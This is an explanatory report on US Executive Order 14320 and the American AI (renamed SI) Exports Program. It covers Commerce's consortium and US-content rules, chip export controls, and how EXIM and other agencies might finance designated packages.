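# Executive Order 14320 and the American AI Exports Program

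## What the order says and what it is for

Executive Order 14320 commits the US government to helping American companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) abroad. Under the order, the Department of Commerce invites groups of companies to propose packages of AI technology for foreign buyers, covering everything from chips to finished applications, and selects some packages as priorities. Other agencies then give those packages priority access to federal loans, insurance, technical assistance and diplomatic help.

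President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), on July 23, 2025. A "stack" is the set of layers that an AI service needs, from chips and data centers at the bottom to applications at the top. Trump signed two other AI orders that day. CSIS's *Unpacking the Trump Administration's Plan to Win the AI Race* (2025), a collection of comments from a Washington think tank, matches each of the three orders to a priority: building AI infrastructure, spreading American AI abroad, and removing ideological bias from AI models.

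The White House published its general strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on the same date. The third and final part, on diplomacy and security, begins with exporting American AI to allies and partners. The full text, reproduced in an archive of AI policy documents as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends the steps that Trump's order instructs agencies to take. Commerce would gather proposals from industry consortia for "full-stack AI export packages", and the State Department and the federal financing agencies would then help close the deals.

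### The five sections

Section 1, which sets out the order's purpose, states that the United States must lead in developing AI and ensure that other countries adopt American AI technologies, standards and "governance models". Section 2 sets two policy aims, to preserve and extend American leadership and to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The order seeks to achieve both by deploying American AI around the world.

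Section 3 creates the American AI Exports Program and gives the Commerce Department 90 days, until October 21, 2025, to set it up. Commerce must issue a public call for proposals from consortia, which are groups of companies bidding together. Each proposal must include a full-stack AI export package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, AI models, security measures, and applications for specific uses such as healthcare or farming. The consortium also names the countries it wants to sell to, explains who will build, own and operate the data centers, and lists the federal help it would like. The Secretary of Commerce selects proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Selected proposals are designated as priority AI export packages.

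Section 4 makes the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an interagency body under the Secretary of State, responsible for coordinating the financing. It also requires the Secretary to write a single government strategy for AI exports and to study the trade barriers that American sellers face abroad. Section 5 limits the order's legal force.

### Which adversaries

The order never mentions China or defines "adversaries". The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), refers only to "adversarial nations". Even the export passage of the Action Plan refers only to "rivals" and "foreign adversary technology".

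Other parts of the plan name China directly. The passage right after the one on exports is headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", and an earlier one tells Commerce to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. At a CSIS event on July 30, 2025, Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, whose office drafted the plan, warned that it would be "a really, really big problem" if most countries ran on an AI stack that was not American and might be an adversary's. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risk, reported that in less than ten minutes he had made clear how important China and its telecoms company Huawei were to the policy. Kratsios has also divided the world into "countries of concern", such as China, and "everyone else", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Science Chief*. China is the main rival that the order is meant to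 displace. Washington usually counts Russia, Iran and North Korea as adversaries too, but none of them has an industry that could supply the rest of the world with chips, cloud services and models.

### Why the administration cares who sells first

Kratsios explained the reasoning with a telecoms precedent in a talk the day after the signing, recorded in Meridian's *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*. He argued that Huawei's 5G equipment had become the default in large parts of the world, and that when American officials later raised security concerns, many governments found it too cumbersome to replace. He wants American AI to become the default before the same can happen with AI.

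Whether AI locks in buyers as 5G does depends on the layer. A data center is a large sunk cost, and its owner will want to use the chips for years. Engineers also tune software for one manufacturer's chips, so switching between Nvidia's and Huawei's means rewriting and retesting code. A ministry that has stored its records with one cloud provider and built its systems on that provider's databases and security tools must copy the data, rebuild the systems and retrain its staff to leave. It also pays both providers for a time. Models are usually the easiest layer to replace. A developer can often swap one for another in days, though a hospital or bank that has customized a model and taken it through safety checks has more to redo.

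A country can therefore buy American hardware and still run Chinese software on it, particularly open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This is one argument for selling the whole stack together. *Promoting the Stack*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggests that a full-stack sale encourages a country buying American chips to commit to American models and applications as well. The 5G comparison is less useful for predicting who wins. Huawei's chief competitors in radio equipment were Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, so the United States had no comparable national supplier to promote, whereas it has several in AI.

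At the CSIS event, Kratsios gave a more practical reason for packages. He said foreign governments, especially in poorer countries, struggle to make sense of the American technology industry's many separate products, while Chinese companies sell turnkey systems that are easy to understand. IAPS asked why such a successful industry should need the government's help with sales, and guessed that poorer countries bring in too little revenue to interest the companies much, while Washington values a presence there for political reasons. IAPS also noted that the administration wants allies to build on American technology, but a package that already includes everything from chips to applications leaves them little to build.

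The other half of the administration's argument is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards for everyone. Some standards take hold without negotiation, because once a country's hospitals and ministries run one company's systems, local engineers learn that company's data formats and programming interfaces, and later suppliers have to match them. Others are set by formal bodies, and the White House complained in the Action Plan that Chinese companies have tried to shape those bodies' standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Section 4 of the order also directs the State Department to help partner countries create regulatory conditions "conducive to the deployment of American AI systems".

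Market share does not reliably bring this kind of influence. European countries rely heavily on American cloud companies, but the European Union still wrote its own AI law. The Action Plan's complaint about "burdensome regulations" extends to the G7 and the OECD, most of whose members are American allies that have bought from American technology companies for decades.

Allies may also dislike the role on offer. Kratsios told ministers at a meeting in South Korea in August 2025 that America meant to be "the global partner of choice" (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, 2025). The London think tank Chatham House had already disputed the word "partner" in *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), objecting that the plan treats the rest of the world as a market that either the United States or China will supply with every layer of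 AI technology. That approach does not easily accommodate a government that hopes to develop some layers itself.

### Export controls and the change of approach

The US government wants to sell AI chips abroad, but it also restricts their sale through export controls, which are legal requirements to get a license before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on AI chips. Whether a chip needs a license depends on how powerful it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The controls still apply after a chip leaves the United States, so a foreign company may also need a US license to resell it to a third country or transfer it to another user in the same country. For advanced AI chips, BIS requires a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent company has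 its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS explained in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it requires these licenses because large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend these controls to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have introduced a worldwide license requirement for certain advanced chips and, according to the law firm Steptoe, the first export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Countries outside a group of close allies would have faced a limit on imports. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, puts the limit at 50,000 graphics processors (the chips that do most AI computing) per country for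 buyers without a special approved status. A government could have doubled its country's quota by signing an agreement with the United States.

Companies were to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025. On May 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule, and Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge, told his enforcement officials to ignore it. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies, and it would have offended dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, until November 2026, when BIS formally repealed it in a regulation that also tightened chip licensing in other respects.

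The think tank CNAS (2025) described the change as a move from restricting American AI abroad to promoting it, which the administration had already signaled through large AI deals with Gulf states. The Biden administration worried about where chips would end up if it allowed too many exports. The Action Plan instead says that failing to meet demand from willing countries would be "an unforced error", because they would turn to America's rivals.

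Trump did not drop the older fear, however. Kratsios said that the "highest end of semiconductors" should stay under export controls, according to Nextgov's *White House tech director breaks down plan to balance AI national security* (2025). On the day BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, it also published guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The export order itself does not loosen any controls. Section 3 requires every proposal to comply with the export rules, so a designated consortium still needs a license wherever the law requires one. IAPS expected the program to appeal most to companies selling to countries where a license is required, since a faster license could be worth more to them than a loan. Where no license is required, companies can sell without joining the program.

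### Legal force

An executive order binds the officials who work for the president, but it cannot do what only Congress can do, such as appropriate money. Section 5 of Order 14320 therefore has agencies carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". The only expense the order assigns is the cost of its own publication, which Commerce pays.

The order does not change any statute. The financing agencies provide the loans, guarantees, investments and feasibility studies in section 4 under powers Congress had already given them, subject to the conditions Congress attached. If the law forbids an agency to finance a deal, a designation from Commerce does not lift the ban. Members of the Economic Diplomacy Action Group must support the chosen packages "to the maximum extent permitted by law", which is only a strong instruction about priorities.

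The order also gives companies no enforceable rights. A consortium cannot sue the government under the order if Commerce turns it down, or if it wins a designation but never gets a loan. A later president could also revoke the order by signing a new one, as Trump did with Joe Biden's main order on AI.

### From "AI" to "SI"

The program has been called the American SI Exports Program since autumn 2026. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The change applies to new correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that earlier regulations, contracts and presidential orders keep their wording.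 The text of Order 14320 therefore still refers to AI. BIS used "SI" throughout its November chip regulation and explained the term in a footnote. But *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

The new term can mislead because AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. For now, the federal term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, as Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name*. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, so a program that forecasts crop yields would qualify. The September order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI to replace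 the borrowed one, but only Congress can write it into law.

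## How a package is assembled and selected

Section 3 of the order lists what a proposal must contain and leaves Commerce to decide almost everything else, including who may take part and how American a package has to be.

### The order's own requirements

Commerce's International Trade Administration (ITA), which promotes American exports, announced the program's launch on October 21, 2025, the order's 90-day deadline, according to ITA's *Press Releases*. The order set no date for the call for proposals, which came more than five months later.

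In a hypothetical package for a hospital network in Kenya, the first of the five layers, hardware, could be servers in a Nairobi data center or computing capacity that the hospitals rent from a cloud company. The second, data, could be software that collects X-rays and lets doctors mark the tumors on them. The third would be a model trained on those X-rays to recognize tumors. The fourth would be security, such as tools that stop an intruder from stealing patient records or tampering with the model. The fifth, the application, would be the program in which a radiologist opens a scan and sees the suspicious areas highlighted.

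Besides the layers, a proposal covers the target markets, the data centers' builders and owners, and the federal help the consortium wants. The White House also requires compliance with more than export controls: a consortium must follow the rules on American investment in sensitive technology abroad and the restrictions on who may receive American goods. (The administration now calls the Defense Department, one of the agencies that Commerce must consult, the Department of War.)

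The Commerce Department added the minimum for American content and the restrictions on who may own the models and which foreign companies may join. None of these rules are in the order. On American content, the order only requires consortia to describe "whether and to what extent" their hardware is made in the United States.

### Who may take part

The Department of Commerce first sought public comment through a request for information, published in the Federal Register on October 28, 2025. Its 28 questions included whether each consortium should have a lead company and under what conditions foreign firms should be able to join. Commerce received 238 comments. It then opened the call for proposals on April 1, 2026, and closed it on June 30, the latest date the order allowed (Department of Commerce, 2026).

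The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The call covered only pre-set consortia, which are standing groups that offer all five layers and do not need a particular buyer. Designated packages go on a "menu" that American officials show to foreign governments and companies.

Each consortium needs an anchor member, which files the proposal and deals with Commerce. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States, and it must affirm that it has sold abroad and can manage deliveries in several countries. The American subsidiary of a foreign company cannot be an anchor, even if the parent is from a close ally.

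In every layer, the company that supplies the largest share by value must also be a member. If one manufacturer provides most of the servers for the Kenyan hospitals, it has to join, while a smaller supplier of cooling equipment can stay outside. One company may cover several layers and belong to several consortia. Commerce set no minimum number of members and does not require a particular legal structure or proof that the members have agreed to take part. The Department of Commerce's *FAQs* say that officials expect such agreements to exist and "encourage" anchors to describe them.

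Commerce bars companies from "countries of concern", as listed in the 2026 defense authorization act, from taking part as members, subcontractors or local partners. The list includes China, and the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) describes the call as excluding Chinese companies and technologies. The ban applies to any company that is registered or has its main place of business in such a country, and to any company majority-owned by that country's government, businesses or citizens. A Kenyan installation firm with a 60% Chinese owner would therefore be ineligible.

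The rules for individual hardware items are less strict. A consortium must disclose any product in the first layer that comes from a country-of-concern company, which suggests that Commerce will tolerate some Chinese cables or fans from an outside vendor. Consortia must also name their largest outside suppliers of hardware, data services and applications, but they generally need not identify smaller subcontractors or local partners, so officials rely largely on what the anchor tells them about those companies.

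### The 51% presumption

Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware layer is US content. US content is the value that comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. A server from an American company does not automatically count as US content, since it may be made in Mexico with chips from Taiwan.

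Suppose that the hardware for the Kenyan hospitals costs $100 million. The prices and percentages below are hypothetical.

| Hardware | Value | US share | US content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | $60 million | 55% | $33 million |
| Storage and networking | $25 million | 40% | $10 million |
| Power and cooling | $15 million | 40% | $6 million |
| Total | $100 million | 49% | $49 million |

This package falls $2 million short. The consortium could switch to power and cooling equipment that costs the same but has 80% US content. That equipment would contribute $12 million instead of $6 million, bringing the total to $55 million, or 55%.

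The original version could still succeed, because the International Trade Administration wrote that missing the presumption does not automatically disqualify a proposal. However, another passage in the same notice treats the hardware test as a requirement with case-by-case exceptions. Commerce may also ask the consortium to adjust its hardware.

The 55% version would not be guaranteed designation, because the Secretary of Commerce must still find that it serves the national interest. The Secretary could reject it over weak cybersecurity or a risk that the chips would end up in China.

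Chips, which account for much of the cost of an AI server, are likely to be the hardest part of the calculation. American companies design most of the leading chips, but factories in Taiwan make many of them. Commerce's short definition of US content refers to "services associated with the manufacturing", which leaves unclear how much of the design work counts.

### Models and foreign champions

For an AI model to qualify, American people or companies must own and control at least 51% of any entity that holds its intellectual property. No country of concern, nor any of its companies or citizens, may own or control that entity through a voting or ownership interest. The general ban on such companies refers to a "majority" interest, but the rule for models omits that word, so a minority Chinese stake might be enough to exclude a model.

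A separate rule covers open-weight models, because an American company can download a foreign one and run it without the developer's help. Such a model can qualify if a company that passes both ownership tests handles its deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. Mistral, a French company, releases some of its models with open weights, so an American company could include one in the Kenyan package.

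It could not do the same with an open-weight model from a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, even if the model ran entirely on American servers. Commerce did not explain how it would treat a model that an American company made by further training a Chinese one. This matters because Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models, and others often build on them.

Foreign companies can join a consortium in lesser roles, but Commerce normally keeps them from being the main hardware supplier or providing a closed model. It makes an exception for "National Champion Enterprises", foreign companies that may fill either role in a package for their own country if the Secretary decides that this would advance American interests. Mistral, for example, could in principle supply a closed model for a package aimed at France but not for one aimed at Kenya. The consortium must request and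 justify the exception. Companies from countries of concern remain ineligible.

The press has used nearly the same phrase for American companies. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) mentioned reports that the government would name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic "AI national champions". EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) attributed the news to the Wall Street Journal, which had reported that the program might include Nvidia among more than two dozen firms. None of the three companies needs the exception that Commerce created for National Champion Enterprises, because all three are American.

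### How Commerce decides

Consortia send their proposals first to a Commerce office that opened as the National AI Center and is now called the National SI Center (International Trade Administration, *National SI Center*, 2026). Officials check that each proposal is complete, and Commerce then reviews it with the other agencies. Commerce promised to designate every package it finds to be in the national interest, with no cap on the number and no scoring formula.

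The Commerce Department considers whether a proposal complies with the rules, advances the order's goals, protects national security and includes sound cybersecurity. A proposal is stronger if the buyers are choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, and if U.S. government involvement could change their decision. But Commerce can designate a package for any foreign market, and a consortium does not have to prove that it needs help. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned against using the program to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

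The Department of Commerce gives examples of why a proposal might fail. The consortium may be unable to confirm that it meets the ownership rules, or someone associated with a member may be under criminal investigation over export controls. Unsuccessful consortia may revise their proposals and try again.

Under the order, designated packages "will be supported through priority access" to federal financing tools. Commerce's offer is more cautious. A package will receive "one or more" of four benefits, when officials judge that this is in the American interest:

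- introductions to foreign officials and help in lobbying for particular deals
- a place at program events
- priority in the review of related export license applications
- priority referral to the federal financing agencies

A designated consortium could therefore get little more than a place at a trade event. Commerce does not guarantee a license, a loan, any particular form of advocacy or a sale. It also reserves the right to help a rival consortium, or an American company outside the program, win the same business.

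### The first 33 packages

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), released on July 6, reported 78 applications. On November 16, Commerce announced its first 33 designations, equal to 42% of the number of applications. The other 45 have not necessarily failed for good, since consortia can resubmit.

The decisions took longer than Commerce had planned. It intended to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days (a later passage in the notice says 14 days) and to decide within another 60 calendar days. A consortium that applied on April 1 could have expected an answer by about June 20, and one that applied on June 30, the final day, by about September 19. The announcement came eight weeks after the later date. Applicants may have caused some of the delay, because the 60 days begin only when Commerce considers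 a proposal complete, and officials can ask for clarifications first. Still, Commerce announced 33 packages together, although it had said it would consider proposals on a rolling basis.

The 33 packages have 19 anchor members, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). AMD leads 11 of the packages, while Nvidia, its competitor in AI chips, leads a single broad one. A company can divide its offers among several consortia or put them all into one, so the number of packages is a poor guide to how much choice foreign buyers have.

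OpenAI is reportedly the only member of its consortium. The rules permit this because Commerce set no minimum membership. However, OpenAI would have to be the largest supplier in all five layers. Commerce values goods at their factory price and services at their contract price, so a company that sells access to its models together with the computing power that runs them might count as the main supplier of both, even if another company made the chips.

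The term "full-stack" is just as flexible. A consortium has to provide "products or services for the functions" in each layer, and Commerce promised to interpret the layers "expansively". Salesforce, best known for its customer-management software, won designation for a package that runs on its own cloud system. According to Stan, the Salesforce subsidiary Informatica manages the data, and customers use AI agents that run on models from Salesforce and other companies. A foreign ministry could buy the whole package as an online service without owning any servers.

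A pre-set consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but a buyer does not have to take them all. The Kenyan hospitals could buy American servers from the menu and run a Chinese application on them, unless their contract or an export license prevented it. This weakens the argument that selling a full stack commits the customer to American technology at every level.

### What industry asked for

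The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for large technology companies, had argued against a rigid format before Commerce wrote the rules. In its comments of December 12, 2025, CCIA (2025) pointed out that many of the companies are fierce competitors and already form different partnerships for different customers. It wanted Commerce to accept temporary, project-based groups alongside formal consortia, and to let companies contribute to particular layers without committing to a fixed combination. It also wanted any company that could deliver the full stack to be able to apply alone, so that it would not have to recruit partners it did not need.

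SEMI (2025), the trade association of the semiconductor manufacturing industry, likewise asked for modular consortia, in which the layers are distinct but work together. Both groups wanted trusted foreign companies to be able to take part. CCIA suggested certifying companies and countries that meet American security standards, while SEMI argued that including vetted foreign participants would reflect how international the industry is and strengthen allied supply chains.

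Neither CCIA's comments nor SEMI's published summary of its comments directly objects to a US-content test. Commerce had asked how much of the companies' products was American but had not yet proposed the 51% figure. SEMI recommended aligning the selection criteria with those of CHIPS for America, the federal program that subsidizes domestic chip production. The final rules conflict most clearly with the two groups' requests on foreign companies. Commerce admitted them as members but let them take the leading hardware role or supply closed models only by exception and only in their home countries. It did not adopt CCIA's certification scheme in the call.

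CCIA got more of what it wanted on the structure of consortia. Commerce set no minimum membership, so companies can apply alone, and it left the legal form open, so partners do not have to create a joint company. CCIA had also asked Commerce to recognize devices such as robots and industrial sensors as part of the stack, and the department's *AI Consortia* page defines an application broadly, as a final "software or hardware product". Partners that compete elsewhere still have to be careful, because designation gives them no immunity from antitrust law.

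Pre-set consortia still had to offer all five layers. For companies that sell only some of them, Commerce offers the on-demand route, in which a group forms around a specific foreign deal and covers only the layers that deal needs. If the Kenyan hospitals already had a data center, for example, an on-demand consortium could offer them just the model, its security and the application.

In March 2026, ITA said that the spring call would include both types of consortium, according to *AI Export Promotion Advanced by DOC*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The April notice postponed the on-demand type, and Commerce later scheduled applications for it to open on November 30. Until then, a company with a customer ready to buy one or two layers had to assemble the other three or four before it could apply, or sell without the program's help.

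## How federal financing reaches a package

A hospital or ministry that wants an American package may not be able to pay for it at once, and local banks may charge high interest or refuse to lend. Section 4 of the order is meant to help such buyers through agencies that already finance exports and overseas projects.

### The Economic Diplomacy Action Group

The Economic Diplomacy Action Group (EDAG) coordinates this work. Congress provided for the group in the Championing American Business Through Diplomacy Act of 2019, and President Biden established it in a memorandum of June 21, 2024. The Secretary of State chairs it, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the US Trade Representative. Trump's order allows the Small Business Administration (SBA) and OSTP to appoint members as well.

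The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM), which finances purchases of American exports, is also a member, as EXIM (2025) noted when Commerce launched the program. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) and the US Trade and Development Agency (USTDA) are presumably members too, because the order instructs members to use tools those two agencies run.

The EDAG has no lending budget. If EXIM is considering a loan for servers and DFC is considering an investment in the building that will house them, the group can bring the two agencies together and press them to move quickly. Each agency still decides under its own statute whether to commit money. EXIM's announcements about AI exports describe its own programs and do not report any EDAG decision on a particular package.

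The White House gave the Secretary of State six tasks in all, to carry out in consultation with the group. Besides writing the export strategy, studying trade barriers and helping partner countries with their regulations, data rules and infrastructure, the Secretary must:

- line up technical, financial and diplomatic resources behind the designated packages
- coordinate American participation in multilateral AI initiatives and in partnerships with individual countries
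- work with the SBA to encourage investment in small American companies that develop AI or make its hardware

Most of this is diplomacy rather than finance. In August 2026, for example, the State Department said it would seek up to $50 million for a system to verify the origin of chips and minerals and speed their shipment between partner countries, starting in Panama, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The system could strengthen a country partnership, but it would not help anyone buy a package.

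### What each agency can offer

EXIM can lend a foreign hospital the money to buy American servers, or guarantee a commercial bank's loan and repay the bank if the hospital defaults. In both cases it covers up to 85% of the contract, and the buyer must pay at least 15% in cash, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank of the United States* (2026), a background report for Congress. EXIM also insures American sellers against foreign customers who fail to pay.

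DFC finances investments abroad. It could buy a stake in a company that builds a data center in Nairobi. Unlike with a loan, the company would not have to repay that money on a schedule. DFC can also finance a project alongside other investors, guarantee its debts, or insure investors against political risks such as war or expropriation. It must supplement private investment rather than replace it, so a data center that can easily attract private money is a poor candidate.

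Congress recently raised the cap on DFC's total commitments from $60 billion to $205 billion, but new commitments fell by 70%, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress More Than Tripled the Credit Limit of an Agency* (2026). DFC therefore seems to be limited more by a shortage of suitable deals than by its lending authority.

The 2018 law that created DFC gave priority to poorer countries. In December 2025, DFC's head of investments, Conor Coleman, said the agency would focus on Latin America and on wealthy countries such as Canada and Australia, which had been outside its remit. He also wanted to invest in AI data centers, according to Bloomberg Law's *US DFC Targets AI, Minerals in Expansion* (2025). DFC's chief executive, Ben Black, later called El Salvador a priority for infrastructure and technology, as Urías reported in *La Corporación Financiera de Desarrollo Internacional de EE.UU.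 apunta a El Salvador* (2026).

USTDA helps at an earlier stage, when a buyer is still deciding what to build. It could pay engineers to study whether Nairobi has enough electricity for a data center, or advise a health ministry on the technical requirements for a contract. Its studies can lead to a sale, but the buyer still needs someone else to finance the servers. USTDA's statute limits it to developing and middle-income countries, and the agency depends on annual appropriations.

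The Small Business Administration's role is minor and concerns American suppliers. Its Office of Investment and Innovation works with private funds that invest in small companies. Such an investment might help a small manufacturer of cooling equipment expand its factory and join a package, but it would not give the foreign customer a loan.

### EXIM's ExportAI Initiative

EXIM has done the most to adapt its rules to the program. On May 21, 2026, its board approved the "AI Strategic Advantage Initiative" (EXIM, *Agenda of the Open and Closed Meeting of the Board of Directors*, 2026) by three votes to none, according to Fang and Fu's *US Export Credit Agency Passes AI Initiative* (2026). EXIM announced the initiative that day under the name ExportAI and predicted that it would unlock "potentially billions" in financing (EXIM, 2026). It has since renamed the initiative ExportSI.

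The main change concerns foreign parts. EXIM treats the American content of a sale as a rough measure of the American jobs it supports, so it normally lends less when more of the content is foreign. Under its traditional rules for longer loans, support cannot exceed 85% of the contract or the value of its US content, whichever is lower. This limit can reduce financing for AI servers, which often contain chips from Taiwan.

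ExportAI lets EXIM count some foreign content when Commerce has designated the export. It also replaces detailed certification of where the parts come from with a simpler statement by the exporter. Buyers can get insurance and loan guarantees for medium-term deals, and direct loans and guarantees for long-term ones. All five layers of a package are eligible.

In one EXIM illustration, counting foreign content adds more than $80 million, or "roughly one-third more EXIM support", which implies about $240 million under the older rules. AI exporters may gain less than this because they already had access to easier terms through EXIM's China and Transformational Exports Program.

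Congress created the China program in 2019 to counter Chinese export subsidies and support American leadership in ten areas, including AI and semiconductors. Exporters in those areas do not have to show that they face a Chinese competitor. They can also get longer repayment periods and more flexible content rules. By law, EXIM must reserve at least 20% of its total financing authority, or $27 billion, for the program.

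The China program accounted for 23.5% of EXIM's approvals by value in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2026). That is about $2 billion across all ten areas, which is small compared with the cost of large AI data centers.

### How much room EXIM has

The law caps EXIM's outstanding loans, guarantees and insurance at $135 billion. At the end of fiscal 2025 the total was $34.8 billion, which left about $100 billion. The White House wants to use this capacity for AI packages, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. EXIM is allowed to take on that much more risk, but it can do so only if enough creditworthy buyers apply. It approved just $8.7 billion in financing for all industries in fiscal 2025.

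AI companies also compete with other borrowers for that room. In February 2026 the board approved a loan of up to $10 billion for Project Vault, a reserve of critical minerals. The next month, EXIM's chairman, John Jovanovic, told senators that the bank was working on more than $71 billion in deals, and mentioned minerals, nuclear energy and advanced manufacturing, according to EXIM (2026). If EXIM approved all those deals, less than $30 billion of the fiscal 2025 room would remain, before counting repayments on older loans.

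Defaults could stop EXIM from lending well before it reached the cap, because it cannot approve new financing if its default rate reaches 2%, until the rate falls. The rate was 1.023% at the end of fiscal 2025. That was about $340 million below the threshold, measured against total exposure, so a few bad loans for large data centers could use up much of the margin. Jovanovic asked Congress to ease the 2% limit.

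International rules also restrict what EXIM can offer. The United States follows an agreement among members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, that sets minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods for government export loans. China is not part of the agreement, so its lenders can offer easier terms. EXIM estimated that China provided $24 billion in medium- and long-term export credit in 2025, compared with $5 billion from EXIM.

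### One sale from designation to loan

Suppose the consortium with the hospital package wins designation, and a Brazilian hospital network needs a loan to buy the version with $100 million of hardware and 55% US content.

Commerce can refer the hospital deal to EXIM as a priority. A consortium can request loans, guarantees, equity and political risk insurance in its proposal, as EconoTimes noted. The order calls for support "to the maximum extent permitted by law", but Commerce left referrals to its officials' discretion. If they declined to refer the deal, perhaps because they doubted the project, the consortium could still approach EXIM itself. A referral is only a recommendation and does not commit EXIM's money.

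A rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in November 2026 requires an export license for advanced chips bound for a Brazilian company. The consortium would need that license before it could receive EXIM financing, according to Particle.news' *EXIM Board Set to Vote on ExportAI Program* (2026). Designation can speed up the review, but the bureau could still refuse the license if it suspected the chips would reach a Chinese user, or set conditions the hospitals would not accept.

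**Underwriting.** EXIM's charter requires a "reasonable assurance of repayment", and ExportAI keeps that standard. The bank would examine the hospitals' finances and the risks of lending in Brazil. The hospitals earn Brazilian reais, so a dollar loan would become harder to repay if the real fell. The servers would also be weak collateral, because their resale value drops as better chips appear.

EXIM must also avoid competing with private lenders. It may ask for evidence that commercial banks will not lend at competitive rates, or that a foreign government is backing a rival offer. EXIM could therefore reject a rich hospital network that can borrow from banks, as well as a poor one that might not repay.

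The size of the loan depends on how EXIM treats the foreign parts. This table compares its traditional rules with an increase of one-third, as in EXIM's illustration, though the actual increase could differ.

| Source of money | Traditional rules | One-third more support |
|---|---|---|
| EXIM loan | $55 million | $73 million |
| Buyer's minimum cash payment | $15 million | $15 million |
| Still to find | $30 million | $12 million |
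| Total | $100 million | $100 million |

Even with the larger loan, the hospitals would have to find another $12 million. They could pay more in cash, borrow from a bank, or ask the consortium for credit. If they could not raise the money, the sale might collapse even after EXIM had agreed to help.

**Approval and payment.** EXIM's staff can approve deals below $25 million, so this loan would go to the board. The board can't vote with fewer than three members, and in August 2026 it had exactly three. The term of one member, Spencer Bachus, ends on January 20, 2027. For a loan above $100 million, EXIM would also have to notify Congress before the board's final decision. Once the board approved the loan and the parties signed the contracts, EXIM could pay for the equipment, and the hospitals would repay the bank over several years.

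No agency appears to have announced financing for a designated package by December 5, 2026, less than three weeks after Commerce named the first 33. In August 2025, before the program opened, EXIM's board approved a $66 million guarantee for a similar sale, a national data center in Côte d'Ivoire with equipment from Cybastion, a small company in Washington (EXIM, 2025). Companies can therefore get help from EXIM without designation, but they do not get ExportAI's special content terms.

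### The December 31 deadline

EXIM's charter and the China program both expire on December 31, 2026. If Congress does not renew the charter, EXIM can manage its existing loans and guarantees but generally cannot approve new ones. Commerce could keep designating packages and referring buyers, but EXIM would have to leave their applications undecided.

Congress has let the charter lapse before, for five months in 2015. Even after the renewal, EXIM's board had too few members to vote until May 2019, which blocked larger deals for nearly four years. Congress has since provided for a temporary board of senior officials to take over if a vacancy lasts too long. This arrangement would help if Bachus left without a replacement, but it would not restore an expired charter.

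EXIM's opponents call it corporate welfare and object to exposing taxpayers to its losses. Supporters argue that it fills gaps in private lending and helps American companies compete with rivals that have government backing. Several bills would renew or expand it:

- S. 3772 would extend the charter and the China program by ten years.
- S. 4781 would raise the lending cap from $135 billion to $205 billion, the same figure as DFC's new cap.
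- S. 5254 would raise the default limit from 2% to 4% and exclude up to $50 billion of China program financing from the calculation.

*US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that lawmakers still had to decide whether to renew EXIM or close it on December 1. A day earlier, *Reauthorizing EXIM to Build Jobs in the United States and Africa* (Stanley, 2026) recommended changes for Congress to include in a renewal.

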